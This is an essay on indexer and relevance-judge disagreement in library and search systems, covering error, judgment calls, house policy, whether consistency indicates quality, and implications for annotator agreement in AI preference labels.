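Experience may even create some differences. David and colleagues asked their four indexers to think aloud as they worked, then to explain a recording of their work and comment on their colleagues' lists. All four followed much the same procedure but had different ideas about what a good list should do. The one who assigned two terms preferred to leave out doubtful ones, because they could bring up the report in searches where it didn't belong. The one who assigned 17 was anxious not to miss anything. A third chose "evaluation" because it would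 help a searcher distinguish this report from others about the same ponds, though two colleagues considered it too general to come first. The indexers also agreed on which colleague's list best followed professional norms, so the other three knew the norms they had departed from. David and colleagues think that indexers gradually adapt the rules they learned in training into a more personal practice.

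### House policy

Two indexers can also disagree because they are following different instructions. The National Agricultural Library told its indexers to use a crop's scientific name before harvest and its common name afterwards, contrary to the instructions in the thesaurus it shared with CAB. An article about growing maize could therefore receive different terms from two indexers who had made no mistake and had no difference of opinion. CAB's indexers also had to choose terms for a printed index first and could then add more for online searching.

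Policies can also affect the level of detail, though Reich and Biever could not always separate policy from individual choice. CAB indexed one article under "rumen gases", while the library listed the three gases by name. For another article, CAB listed five species of grass where the library gave a single botanical family. CAB had 13 indexing units at the time, and up to three might handle the same document, which may be why the number of terms per article varied more irregularly in CAB's records.

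Comparisons within one agency remove most of these policy differences and have tended to produce higher scores. In Painter's study, the US military's technical information agency indexed 94 reports a second time. The second set included 62% of the original terms, or about 48% by Hooper's measure, which is close to the figures for MEDLINE. The National Agricultural Library reached 86% when it re-indexed 99 items, far above its later agreement with CAB. The dates, vocabularies and measures all differ, so we can't attribute the gap to policy alone. But policy probably contributed, given how specific some of the instructions were.

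### What happens with many indexers

Most studies compare only two indexers' lists, but it takes a larger group to show whether a term found on just one list is an eccentric choice or one that a third of the profession would make. Olson and Wolfram (2008), in *Syntagmatic relationships and indexing consistency on a larger scale*, asked 64 students on a master's course in library and information science to assign up to five terms to the same article. A few terms were popular, and the rest formed a long tail that few students chose. The number of students choosing each term fell steeply from the most popular term to the least, though it did not strictly follow a power law, the pattern common in things like city populations.

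Certain terms also tended to occur together on students' lists. Most of these links came from a shared context, as with "Owls" and "Rats" in the owl article, rather than from similar meanings. Olson and Wolfram do not generalise from one article and a group of non-experts, but they suggest that an index built from many people's terms might be useful, because searchers also approach a document in different ways.

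Two older studies found a similar spread. In one that Rodgers reported in 1961, 16 people who knew the subject chose keywords for 20 papers. Of the different words they chose, 52% were each chosen by only one person, 14% by half the group, and less than 1% by everyone. They could use any word they liked, which would increase the share of words that only a few people chose. In 1954, Lilley asked 340 new library school students which headings they would expect a catalogue to use for each of six books. They suggested an average of 62 different headings per book.

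A score for a pair of indexers doesn't show this distribution. Suppose that every indexer assigns the same three core terms to a document and has a 10% chance of adding each of 30 others. Their lists will average six terms, and two indexers will typically score about 38% by Hooper's measure. The list length and score would be about the same if the indexers had no agreed core and instead had a 55% chance of choosing any given one of 11 plausible terms.

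The studies with large groups look more like the first case, with some popular terms and many rare ones. These studies involved students or people choosing their own keywords. The evidence is less direct for professionals using a controlled vocabulary, but their higher agreement on central topics suggests that they also share a core of terms, and that much of their disagreement is about what to add to it.

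## Is indexers' disagreement error or legitimate difference?

A term that only one indexer assigned may be a mistake, or it may be a good term that the others considered too minor. A consistency score is the same either way, so researchers have to find out why the lists differ. They differ for three main reasons, all of which could affect the owl article.

Suppose a hurried indexer assigns "Rice" because the last paragraph mentions rice farmers. This is a mistake, because the agency's rules exclude suggested future applications. The indexer would probably withdraw the term if a colleague pointed this out.

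Two other indexers work for the same database, follow the same instructions and read the article carefully. One thinks the cost table is reason enough to add the term "Cost analysis", and the other does not. This is a judgment call, because each can give a sensible reason and neither would be wrong to keep their view after hearing the other's.

An indexer at an international database assigns the term "Malaysia" to an article, while an indexer at a Malaysian agricultural library leaves it out because nearly everything in that library concerns Malaysia and the term would hardly narrow a search. The two indexers have different purposes, but they may agree completely about the article and even about what each group of users needs.

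Judgment calls and differences of purpose can both be legitimate, but only differences of purpose disappear when everyone works for the same users. Whether a difference counts as an error depends on the rules. Steele (2011), in *The wisdom of the cataloguers*, notes that a strict reading of the rules for Library of Congress Subject Headings requires the same heading for the same book everywhere, whatever local readers need. Under that reading, leaving out "Malaysia" to suit a local library would be a mistake. The rules also define an important topic as one that takes up at least 20% of the work, but careful people could still disagree about "Cost analysis", depending on whether they measure the cost comparison by its length or by its place in the argument.

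### Is there a right answer?

Steele recounts a dispute among librarians over this question. In 1991, Dorothy Gregor and Carol Mandel argued that libraries had to accept inconsistency as inevitable. Thomas Mann replied in 1997 that cataloguers who fully understood the Library of Congress headings should arrive at the correct one every time. He relied on the rule of specific entry, under which cataloguers use the heading that fits the subject most exactly. This rule should leave only one heading when several seem possible, so Mann concluded that there is an "objective right and wrong in subject heading assignment".

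Mann's argument works well for choosing between "Rats" and "Rodents". It is less help with "Cost analysis", where the indexers disagree about whether the topic needs a term at all. The right level of specificity also depends on the work. "Sociology" is a broad heading, but it is the right one for an introductory sociology textbook, so a cataloguer has to decide what a book is about before applying the rule.

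In 1993, Elaine Svenonius and Dorothy McGarry made a more limited claim. According to Hjørland's *Consistency in Knowledge Organization* (2006), they hypothesised that at least 80% of subject heading assignments are clearly right or wrong. After studying 100 books, they concluded that objectivity is possible. To make cataloguers more consistent, they recommended better cross-references between headings, more notes explaining what headings cover, and better training. These measures would help if cataloguers disagreed mainly because they misunderstood the vocabulary, but would do much less to reduce disagreement over judgment calls.

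Even if Svenonius and McGarry were right, many books could lack a single correct set of headings. The three university libraries in Tang's comparison averaged 2.6 to 2.9 headings per book. If each of three headings independently has an 80% chance of being clearly right or wrong, all three will be clear for only 51% of books.

Hjørland objects to what he sees as the assumption behind most consistency research, that one best indexing exists and most indexers come close to it. In his view, an indexer chooses what is important in a document from a particular point of view and for the goals of a particular service, which makes indexing more like interpretation than measurement. He is right about cases like "Malaysia", since no one can learn from the owl article alone whether a given library's users need that term. But his objection doesn't make every choice legitimate, because one can recognise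 a bad term without believing that a single best list exists. Once a service has decided what it wants and told its indexers, "Rice" is wrong for that service.

Steele goes further and calls inconsistencies entirely legitimate expressions of cataloguers' different interpretations. He also cites David Bade's criticism that most researchers have counted how often indexers agree without asking whether the terms they chose are appropriate. To answer that question, a researcher has to decide which heading is correct, which is the same subjective judgment the cataloguers make.

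Steele collected 36 records for Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* from 20 academic libraries in six countries. The subject headings included "Learning and scholarship" on 32 records, "Civilization--History" on 21, and "Postmodernism" and "Knowledge, Theory of" on 12 each. It is hard to call any of these wrong. But Foucault's book is unusually difficult to place in one discipline, so this example is weak evidence of how often cataloguers make mistakes on ordinary books. And because libraries copy records from each other, the 36 records may represent far fewer than 36 decisions.

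The two sides are partly answering different questions. Svenonius and McGarry could be right that a competent judge can usually tell whether a heading suits a book, even if Hjørland is also right that no single list of headings is best. For example, a judge might approve all four of the common headings for Foucault, though few of the cataloguers had used all four.

### The same indexer, months later

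If indexers differed only because of random slips, they would disagree with their own earlier work about as much as with each other's. Hurwitz (1969), in *A study of indexer consistency*, made this comparison using books indexed chapter by chapter. Indexers re-indexed some of their own chapters after four to six months. They also re-indexed chapters from a book handled by a colleague with a similar subject background and similar experience. Without this matching, differences in expertise could have made colleagues look less consistent with each other.

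Iivonen had indexers repeat their work after a month and found that they agreed with their own earlier work clearly more than with each other, both in the terms they used and in the concepts they selected. Raya Fidel found the same pattern among people searching databases, and the gap was especially clear for a difficult request. If difficulty had only caused more random slips, searchers should also have agreed less with themselves.

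A substantial part of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between indexers, which is evidence against carelessness as the main cause. But a lasting difference can still be an error, since an indexer who misunderstood a rule during training may break it in the same way for years. An inconsistent indexer may also be making no error. Someone who includes "Cost analysis" in March and leaves it out in July may have had a good reason both times.

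Indexers' agreement with their own earlier work is also far from perfect. In *Automatic Indexing*, an early survey for the US National Bureau of Standards, Stevens noted wide variation within one person's work as well as between people, even when the vocabulary and the users' interests were well established. If indexers repeat the task after only a month, they may still remember their first lists, which would make self-agreement look higher than it is.

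### Different terms, same concept

Another test is whether disagreement disappears when researchers compare concepts instead of terms. In one of Iivonen's studies, ten indexers indexed the same ten books. They selected an average of 3.5 concepts per book but used 167 different terms among them, only three of which all ten used. They agreed considerably more on concepts than on terms. Iivonen (1990), *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment*, compared indexers from several organisations, and agreement again differed clearly depending on whether she counted terms, concepts or broader aspects.

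Tang's data show a similar change. For each book, he calculated the number of headings that all three libraries used as a percentage of the distinct headings that any of them used. The median was 50% for exact headings and 86% when he compared only the part of each heading before any subdivision.

Some disagreements over wording involve error, such as when an indexer uses "Rodents" even though "Rats" is available. But when one indexer uses "Planting date" and another uses "Sowing date", neither is necessarily wrong.

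Comparing concepts doesn't always produce high agreement. *Common Entities and Missing Properties* (Iivonen and Kivimaki, 1998) compared how 49 articles published in Finland were indexed in KINF, a Finnish database of library and information studies, and LISA, an international one. It counted synonyms and most broader and narrower terms as the same concept, but agreement by Hooper's measure was still only 34%. One article was an interview study of public libraries as a source of information. Both databases indexed it under "public libraries". KINF also used "information need", "information seeking", "everyday life" and "library use", while LISA used "Finland" and "user surveys". All of these terms seem reasonable for an article on that subject.

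Some of the disagreement probably came from the databases' different purposes. LISA often included "Finland" where KINF left it out. Iivonen and Kivimaki suggest that the concept helps users of an international database sort articles but is of little use in a Finnish one. This is a real example of the "Malaysia" case. They add that the omission still disadvantages Finnish users, because searchers use places to narrow their results.

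But places explain only a small part of the difference between the databases. About 24 of the concepts that LISA had and KINF lacked were places, which is 12% to 19% of all the concepts found in just one database, depending on which of the article's slightly inconsistent totals one uses. Ignoring places in both databases would raise agreement only from 34% to about 35%, since some of the shared concepts were places too.

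KINF's higher number of concepts per article, 4.8 against LISA's 3.6, is harder to explain. Finnish articles may matter more to a Finnish database, which would be another difference of purpose. But Iivonen and Kivimaki also suspect that LISA's indexers worked from English abstracts of the Finnish articles. If so, the indexers may have left out concepts because they never saw them, and the disagreement would be closer to error.

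### Counting mistakes

Kedar, in *Factors Influencing Subject Cataloging of Monographs*, tried to identify the mistakes directly. A panel of three experienced indexers established one correct record for each of 50 non-fiction books in Hebrew. Sixteen library science students, who had taken a one-semester course in indexing, then indexed all 50. Kedar compared their 800 records with the panel's and sorted the mistakes into nine types, following the ISO standard. She did the same with the records that the Israeli Center for Libraries had made for these books. The table gives each type as a share of all mistakes:

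| Type of mistake | Students | Center |
|---|---|---|
| Term for a minor subject, less than 20% of the book | 45.3% | 57.1% |
| Term for a subject that is not in the book | 20.8% | 10.7% or less |
| Term that is too broad | 16.5% | 21.4% |
| Broad term alongside its own narrower term | 16.5% or less | 10.7% |

Almost anyone would agree that assigning a term for a subject that is not in the book is an error. Such errors made up a fifth of the students' mistakes, so Steele can't be right that inconsistencies are entirely legitimate, at least among beginners. Iivonen also found that errors lowered consistency and seemed difficult to control.

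The most common type in both groups, terms for minor subjects, is less clearly error. The 20% threshold makes a judgment about importance right or wrong only for people who have agreed to use it. Kedar recommended that the Center adopt a clear written policy on indexing, so its staff may have broken a rule that they had never been clearly given.

The Center's percentages are also less precise than they look. They are consistent with a total of only 28 mistakes, which would make each mistake worth almost four percentage points. More importantly, they are shares of the mistakes, not of all the disagreement. Because everyone was compared with one correct record, a sensible decision that differed from the panel's would look like a mistake. Bade's criticism therefore applies here too, however experienced the panel is.

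### Choosing a term and accepting one

Another approach is to ask indexers whether terms that someone else assigned are acceptable. Pouliquen, Steinberger and Ignat, in *Automatic Annotation of Multilingual Text Collections with a Conceptual Thesaurus*, did this at the European Commission while testing indexing software. The texts were official documents such as regulations, resolutions and parliamentary questions, and the terms came from Eurovoc, a thesaurus of about 6,000 mostly abstract terms such as "Fishery management".

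Two professional indexers, one for English and one for Spanish, reviewed terms for texts that other specialists had already indexed. They did not know which terms came from those specialists and which came from the software. They could mark a term as good, as acceptable although a broader or narrower one would have been better, as bad but related, or as simply bad. They could also mark it "unknown". This is how they judged the earlier indexers' terms:

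| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Texts reviewed | 162 | 98 |
| Good | 74% | 84% |
| Acceptable, but a broader or narrower term would be better | 4% | 3% |
| Total accepted | 78% | 87% |

These figures are far above the agreement that researchers usually find when indexers choose terms separately. Both can be accurate, because accepting a term is easier than choosing it. A reviewer only has to judge that the term suits the text, while an indexer has to think of it and prefer it to other suitable terms.

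Texts usually had more suitable terms than would fit on the list. In the English collection, the earlier indexers had assigned an average of 5.65 terms per text. Counting terms from either source, the English reviewer judged an average of 8.15 per text correct, and the Spanish reviewer 11.6. Pouliquen and colleagues explain that lists must be short, so indexers are supposed to leave out appropriate but less relevant terms.

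The software's results show the same gap. About 46% of its top six Spanish terms matched the earlier indexers' lists, but the Spanish reviewer accepted 82% of its top five and 75% of its top eight. Although these percentages aren't strictly comparable because they come from different numbers of texts, the reviewer must have accepted many terms that the earlier indexers had not chosen.

The gap between choosing and accepting is good evidence that two different lists can both be acceptable, but weaker evidence that each list was as good as it should have been. Reviewers may be lenient, because it is easy to find a reason for a plausible term once someone has suggested it. These two reviewers did not approve everything, and the English reviewer rejected 45% of the software's top eleven terms. But the researchers did not report adding terms they knew to be wrong, so we can't tell how many mistakes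 the reviewers would have missed.

Each language also had only one reviewer. Pouliquen and colleagues attribute the difference between 78% and 87% partly to one reviewer being more generous than the other, so another pair might have produced quite different figures. They also describe the results as agreement between annotators and compare them with earlier studies, in which indexers' lists overlapped by 20% to 80%. This comparison is misleading if those studies measured whether people chose the same terms.

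Mann could also fairly reply that a term the reviewer accepted may still be the wrong choice. If the rules require the most relevant terms, an indexer who picks a suitable but minor one has broken them, and a reviewer who judges each term separately might not object. But some of the rejected terms may have been judgment calls on which the reviewer disagreed with the indexer.

Preference labels usually record only a choice, so they don't show whether the annotator would have accepted the other response too.

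### How much disagreement has each cause?

The reviewers rejected 22% of the assigned terms in English and 13% in Spanish. These figures are the closest thing here to an error rate for professional indexers, but the share of disagreement that comes from mistakes could be quite different.

A rough calculation can estimate how much of the disagreement comes from mistakes and how much from choices among acceptable terms. Suppose that the reviewers were right about every term, and that two indexers each assign 5.65 terms to a text, as in the English collection. If they make no mistakes and pick at random from the 8.15 terms that the English reviewer considered correct, they will agree about 53% of the time by Hooper's measure. If 22% of each indexer's terms are mistakes, and the two never make the same one, agreement falls to about 27%. With the Spanish reviewer's figures, it falls from about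 32% to 23%. Mistakes would then account for about 36% of the disagreement in English and 12% in Spanish, and choices among acceptable terms would account for the rest.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Real indexers don't choose at random, and they agree more about central topics. When two of Tang's libraries agreed on a heading, the third also had it 87% of the time, although copied records may have raised that figure. If acceptable choices overlap more than random ones would, judgment calls cause less disagreement, and mistakes account for a larger share of the total. The share of mistakes would also look too small if reviewers were lenient and too large if they were strict.

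How much disagreement comes from differences of purpose depends on which indexers a researcher compares. Such differences can explain part of the disagreement between KINF and LISA. They should explain very little when colleagues at one agency index for the same users under the same instructions, yet those colleagues still disagree about a large share of their terms. Random slips can't be the whole explanation, because these colleagues agree with themselves more than with each other. The main cause is most likely that careful colleagues make different judgment calls, especially about secondary topics, but misunderstandings that persist for years would produce some of the same results.

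The evidence is weakest on omissions. A reviewer can reject "Rice" when it is on the list, but can't tell from the list why an indexer left out "Cost analysis". The indexer may have considered the topic and decided against it, or may never have noticed the table. A researcher would have to ask the indexer, as David and colleagues did in Quebec.

In a better test of mistakes, indexers would review a mixture of their colleagues' terms, their own terms from months before and some deliberately wrong ones. The share of wrong terms they accepted would measure their leniency. Their own terms would provide a baseline. If an indexer rejected 15% of their own earlier terms and 15% of a colleague's, that would be no evidence that the colleague makes more mistakes.

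## Does more consistent indexing mean better indexing?

Finding mistakes in an index requires skilled reviewers, who may themselves be too lenient or too strict. Measuring consistency takes much less work. A database producer can index a sample of documents twice and count the shared terms, without deciding which terms are right or asking searchers what they need.

Golub and colleagues report that people have often used consistency to judge indexing in working databases that had no gold standard, as Rolling suggested in 1981. But Rolling also distinguished consistency from quality and effectiveness. He defined quality as how accurately the indexing represents a document's content, and effectiveness as whether searchers retrieve the document every time it is relevant to their query. He showed that the three do not necessarily rise in proportion.

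Indexers can be consistent and still leave out a term that searchers need. Suppose that every indexer at a database assigns the owl article "Biological pest control", "Owls", "Rats", "Oil palms" and "Malaysia", and leaves out "Cost analysis". Their consistency is perfect and their terms describe the article accurately, but a plantation manager who searches for comparisons of pest control costs will miss it.

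### Cooper's counterexample

The best-known criticism of using consistency to judge quality is Cooper (1969), *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?* Cooper stated two hypotheses about how consistency might be related to quality, then gave a counterexample in which both failed. After a mathematical analysis, he concluded that the relationship between consistency and successful retrieval was subtler than one might expect. He argued that consistency measurements would have "little meaning as clues to indexing quality" until someone derived equations for that relationship.

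Iivonen makes a similar point with two ice fishers who ignore warnings, set out from the same cove at the same time, and both fall through the thin ice. She observes that their choices were highly consistent but hardly sensible. Her example of a person being consistent with their own past behaviour is a driver who always tries to overtake a certain kind of slow car, even when it is dangerous.

Fugmann (1992), in *Book Reviews*, thought that Cooper's paper should have settled whether more consistent indexing is better indexing. He was reviewing a textbook by Lancaster, who had also written that quality and consistency "are not the same". Fugmann was right that consistency doesn't guarantee quality, since one counterexample disproves a guarantee. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the two diverge. If more consistent indexing is usually better, consistency is still useful evidence of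 quality, despite the exceptions. Whether it is useful evidence depends on other facts about the indexers and searchers.

### Agreeing with searchers

Suppose many articles in a database deal with the same subject. The vocabulary has two terms for it, T and U, and each indexer assigns one of them to each article. Searchers always ask for T. Recall, the share of the wanted documents that a search finds, measures their success.

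If every indexer assigns U, consistency is 100% and recall is zero. If each indexer instead assigns T or U with equal probability, consistency falls to 50% but recall rises to 50%, which is better for searchers.

The two figures follow from a simple formula. Suppose that all the indexers choose independently and have the same probability, p, of assigning T. Two of them agree when both choose T or both choose U, so:

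consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

recall = p

| Chance that an indexer assigns T | Consistency | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

A producer who measures 82% consistency can't tell from that figure whether searchers are finding nine-tenths of the articles or one-tenth. A training course that raised consistency from 50% to 82% could have left them finding either share. To find out, the producer would have to learn which term searchers use.

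Real searchers vary more than the ones in this example. Iivonen reports that agreement between searchers on their search terms has ranged from 27% to 64% across studies. In one study, the sets of documents that different people found for the same request overlapped by only 17% on average. If half the searchers in the invented database ask for T and half for U, average recall is 50% whenever indexers assign only one of the terms to each article, whether they all choose the same term or choose at random. Assigning both terms to every article would raise recall to 100%.

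Consistency can still help searchers, because they can learn a convention if indexers keep to it. If every indexer assigns U, the producer can add an instruction to the vocabulary that sends searchers from T to U, and recall goes from zero to 100%. If half the articles are under T and half under U, the same instruction leaves searchers with only half of what they want. They may not notice, because a search that finds half the relevant articles looks more successful than one that finds nothing.

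People have made a similar argument for software that adds links between passages of text. Furner, Ellis and Willett (1999), in *Inter-Linker Consistency in the Manual Construction of Hypertext Documents*, note that a program creates links in a consistent way that readers might get used to. They cite Thistlewaite, who put consistency first in a list of criteria for good links.

### What disagreement costs a searcher

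Many researchers believed that consistent indexing leads to better searches. In 1989, Lois Mai Chan wrote that earlier studies indicated a direct correlation between consistency and retrieval effectiveness. Iivonen cites Chan as an example of the belief that consistent indexing produces good catalogues. Ellis, Furner-Hines and Willett (1994) write in *On the Measurement of Inter-Linker Consistency and Retrieval Effectiveness in Hypertext Databases* that people considered studies of indexers significant because the studies shared the assumption that consistency and effectiveness were related.

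The case for consistency, as Furner and colleagues describe it, is that if professional indexers can't agree on the terms for a document, a searcher has little hope of guessing which ones an indexer used.

Stevens estimated how many relevant documents a searcher could miss when someone else did the indexing. Suppose the searcher looks for documents indexed under all three of the terms A, B and C, and there is a 50% chance that the indexer assigned each term to a relevant document. If the three chances are independent, the searcher finds only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the documents they would consider relevant. At 80% consistency, the same calculation gives 51%, about four times as many.

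Stevens also gives a calculation by O'Connor for the opposite problem, in which indexers assign terms too freely. If half the papers listed under each of three terms don't belong there, and those errors are independent, only one in eight of the papers found by a search for all three terms belongs under all of them.

The 12.5% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It is based on the indexer using 50% of the searcher's terms, which is different from 50% consistency by Hooper's measure. Two lists of equal length that score 50% by Hooper's measure share two-thirds of their terms, which would give a recall of about 30% (two-thirds cubed). The result also depends on requiring all three terms. If the searcher accepted any document with at least two of them, recall would be 50% under the original assumptions, though the search would probably also return more irrelevant documents.

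The assumption of independence also seems too pessimistic. Stevens reports 700 simulated three-term searches of about 20 documents, which people had indexed with a vocabulary of fewer than 100 terms. If a person would have given a document a particular term, there was a 58.4% chance that another indexer had also given it that term. If these chances were independent, a three-term search would find about 20% of the relevant documents. The searches found 26.4%, perhaps because some documents were easier to index than others, but still missed nearly three-quarters of the relevant documents.

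The same test included documents indexed by a computer program. A search on a single term had a 55.8% chance of finding a given document, and a three-term search found 24.7% of the relevant documents. A program gives the same result each time if its input hasn't changed, so it can be perfectly consistent with itself. But the simulated searchers did slightly worse with the program's terms than with another person's.

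But the "searchers" in these simulations were people who had indexed the documents, so their searches were another test of agreement between indexers. This may be realistic for a research group that indexes and searches its own reports, but it could be misleading for a public database, whose users may never have seen its thesaurus. In the database where everyone assigns U, Stevens's calculation would give a recall of 100%, but people searching for T would find nothing.

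The correlation Chan described could also be due to the articles' subjects. MEDLINE articles with high agreement tended to have more terms for things such as organs and chemicals, which searchers can probably also name easily. Articles on such subjects could score well on both consistency and retrieval without one causing the other. To show that consistency itself helps, researchers would have to compare more and less consistent indexing of the same documents and see which worked better for people who had not done the indexing.

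### A test with hypertext links

Ellis, Furner-Hines and Willett studied the relationship between consistency and quality in a similar task, adding links between related paragraphs of a text. These links help people find information much as index terms do, because a reader who finds one useful paragraph can follow a link to another.

To produce the links, Furner and colleagues chose five texts by members of their department at the University of Sheffield, each a thesis, article or book. The texts ranged from 23 to 347 paragraphs. They gave each text to five student volunteers, who worked separately and linked the paragraphs whose contents they thought were related. This produced 25 sets of links and 50 pairs of sets to compare, ten for each text.

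The volunteers agreed very little. With one way of representing the links, their median score was 3% on the Dice coefficient, which has the same formula as Rolling's measure. The mean was higher, at 12%, because a few pairs of volunteers who had linked the same journal article scored as high as 50%. Agreement was generally low across the 27 similarity measures the researchers tried.

Ellis, Furner and Willett (1996), in *On the creation of hypertext links in full‐text documents*, ran searches in the linked texts and compared the results with the consistency scores. They report that they could not draw the same conclusions about consistency and effectiveness from this comparison as comparable studies of indexers had.

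This is only weak evidence that consistency and quality are unrelated in indexing. Most of the consistency scores were close to zero, so the researchers had few consistent sets of links to compare with the inconsistent ones. The volunteers also had far more freedom than an indexer with a thesaurus, since 347 paragraphs can form about 60,000 pairs. Consistency and quality could be related among professional indexers even if data like these don't show it.

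The result does show that the relationship can't be assumed to hold for a new task. Even so, Furner and colleagues wrote three years later that when the people who make links agree little with each other, we should expect them to agree little with their readers, and retrieval to be less effective. That may well be true, but their own searches had not established it.

### Can indexing be good without being consistent?

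Dagobert Soergel treats correctness and consistency as separate characteristics of indexing in *Indexing and retrieval performance* (1994). According to a summary of his view by Golub and colleagues, who include Soergel, highly correct indexing is also highly consistent, but highly consistent indexing may be incorrect. Low consistency would therefore indicate that the indexing is not highly correct.

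Suppose a document has exactly ten correct terms, and two indexers each assign ten terms, of which nine are correct. Each missed only one correct term, so their lists share at least eight terms. By Hooper's measure, they score at least 8/12, or 67%. If two lists of that length scored only 48%, the average for main headings in MEDLINE, at least one indexer must have had fewer than nine correct terms.

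This reasoning holds only if each text has a single correct list of terms. When a text has more acceptable terms than the list has room for, as the European Commission's texts usually did, two indexers can disagree widely without either making a mistake. Low consistency is therefore good evidence of error only when the rules determine which acceptable terms belong on the list.

Low consistency may also do little harm to people who search only for a document's main subject. Suppose each indexer assigns five terms to a document, everyone includes the main subject, and no two indexers choose the same additional terms. Any two lists share only one of the nine different terms between them, so consistency is 11%. But a search for the main subject still finds every document about it. Researchers have found a less extreme version of this pattern among professional indexers, who agree more about central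 topics than about side topics.

The opposite problem can arise if an agency tries to raise its consistency score. Imagine again that every indexer assigns the same three core terms to a document and has a 10% chance of adding each of 30 others. Two indexers typically score about 38%. If the agency tells them to stop after the core terms, the score rises to 100%. Searches for the core topics are unaffected, but searches for the side topics, which used to find about a tenth of the relevant documents, now find none. If those topics matter to some users, the index has become worse for them even though its consistency score is much higher.

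Soergel concludes that retrieval performance depends chiefly on how well the indexing fits the individual query's requirements and how well the searcher adapts the query to the system. By that standard, the same index terms can be good for one search and poor for another. A consistency score contains no information about the searches, so it can't show whether the indexing suits them.

### When agreement is evidence of quality

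Consistency is evidence of quality when indexers aim at a standard that users share and make their mistakes independently of each other.

Suppose the rules require term T and searchers also use it. Each indexer assigns T with probability p and otherwise makes a slip, and two indexers' slips almost never coincide. The indexers then agree only when both choose T, so consistency is about p² and p is about its square root. At 81% consistency, an indexer chooses the right term about 90% of the time, and at 49%, about 70%. Under these conditions, recall rises with consistency, so a producer can monitor quality without asking searchers.

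Consistency doesn't show that indexing is good if indexers make the same mistakes. Two people who learned the same wrong interpretation of a rule will agree whenever they apply it. In Kedar's study, assigning terms for minor subjects was the most common type of mistake among both the students and the professionals, so indexers could easily make the same errors. Copied catalogue records are a more obvious problem, since a copy adds no evidence that the terms are right.

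The inference from consistency to quality also fails if the indexers share a standard that differs from the users'. A group of ornithologists might index the owl article carefully and independently, and all leave out the cost comparison. Their high consistency would be good evidence that they had applied their own standard accurately, but not that plantation managers could find the article. To check that, a producer would have to compare the index with the managers' actual search requests.

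The same logic should apply to preference labels, although the studies of indexers did not test this. In the landlord example, several annotators who know little about housing law might all prefer response A because its five steps sound confident. Their agreement would be 100%, but the response could still make a tenant miss a deadline. Agreement would be better evidence of a good response if each annotator had checked the law, because any mistakes they still made would be more likely to differ.

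Clearer instructions can also raise agreement without improving the labels. If a company told annotators always to prefer the longer response, kappa would probably rise close to 1, whether or not users wanted longer answers. A developer who trains only on pairs that annotators agree about assumes that their agreement reflects what users need. The developer could test this by giving some of the same pairs to people who will use the model, such as tenants trying to recover a deposit, and comparing their choices with the annotators'.

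## What happens when disputed human judgments are used to train or grade a machine?

People who build search systems have had to work with disputed judgments since the 1950s. To compare two systems, they run the same requests through both and ask someone to decide which retrieved documents answer each request. Researchers call these decisions relevance judgments and treat them as ground truth when they calculate each system's precision and recall.

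### The first search test

The first such test on record failed because the judges disagreed. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, describes it, drawing on a 1956 report by Gull. The test compared a US military agency, which indexed by subject headings, with Documentation Inc., a company that indexed by single words that searchers could combine. Each group indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched for answers to 98 requests, and judged the retrieved documents separately.

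One group judged 2,200 documents relevant and the other 1,998, but many of these were different documents. To resolve the disagreement, each group reviewed the other's choices and accepted some more documents as relevant. They still agreed on only 30.9%, and the comparison of the two indexes stopped there.

Both groups had an interest in the outcome, so the test doesn't show how much impartial judges would have disagreed. According to Saracevic, later researchers learned from it to rely on a single judge for each request. That gives every document one label but leaves no record of whether a second judge would have chosen differently.

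### How far relevance judges agree

Researchers usually measure overlap, which is Hooper's measure applied to the documents that two judges call relevant. After reviewing the experiments, Saracevic tentatively puts the overlap between different groups of people at around 30%, rising to 80% or more among experts under laboratory conditions. Overlap drops as more judges join, because a new judge can only shrink the set of documents that every judge accepts and enlarge the set that at least one judge accepts.

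Subject knowledge seems to matter more here than it did in the indexing tests of the 1960s. In 1967, Rees and Schultz asked 153 people to judge 16 documents on diabetes for a real research project. Agreement was 58% among medical researchers and 40% among medical librarians who did not work as searchers.

Relying on one judge doesn't remove inconsistency either. Since 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a regular comparison of search systems. One assessor normally judges the documents for each request. Some TREC collections contain near-identical documents, such as reissued news reports. In *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson checked whether the assessors had given both copies the same label. Among pairs with at least one copy marked relevant,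 15% to 19% had conflicting labels. In one collection, the figure reached 24% when the comparison used all three grades of relevance.

Conflicts were more common when the assessor saw the second copy much later. In one year's collection, pairs with conflicting labels were on average 133 documents apart in the judging order, compared with 32 for pairs with matching labels. The assessors had probably forgotten the first copy or let their standard drift. It is hard to defend both labels when the documents are almost the same, so some apparent disagreement between two judges must be error by one of them.

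### Changing the judges

In 1996, Harter argued that researchers could no longer assume that variation in human judgments left their test results unchanged. Saracevic found seven studies that had tested this assumption and believed there were no others.

Lesk and Salton ran the earliest of these tests in 1968. Eight students and librarians posed 48 requests and judged 1,268 abstracts against their own requests. Each then judged the abstracts for six requests that someone else had posed, and the overlap with the original judgments was 30%. Lesk and Salton scored three search techniques against four sets of judgments: the requesters', the second judges', only the documents both had accepted, and all the documents either had accepted. The techniques ranked in the same order with all four sets.

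Two years later, Cleverdon compared 19 indexing languages, or ways of choosing and combining index terms, on 42 questions in aerodynamics. He then replaced the original judgments with those of three subject experts in turn. The three new rankings of the languages correlated with the original ranking at 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order.

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) repeated the exercise on a larger scale with TREC data. In one test, two additional assessors rejudged documents for 49 requests. In the other, people at the University of Waterloo judged more than 13,000 documents for another 50 requests. The table lists these results with the earlier ones, including those of Kazhdan, Burgin, and Wallis and Thom.

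| Researchers | Methods or systems compared | Agreement between judges | Ranking with different judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | 3 | 30% | Unchanged |
| Cleverdon | 19 | Not given | Almost the same |
| Kazhdan | 7 | Not given | One exception |
| Burgin | 6 | 40% | No noticeable difference on average |
| Wallis and Thom | 2 | 48% | Changed |
| Voorhees, first test | 33 | 30% | Few swaps |
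| Voorhees, second test | 74 | 33% | Few swaps |

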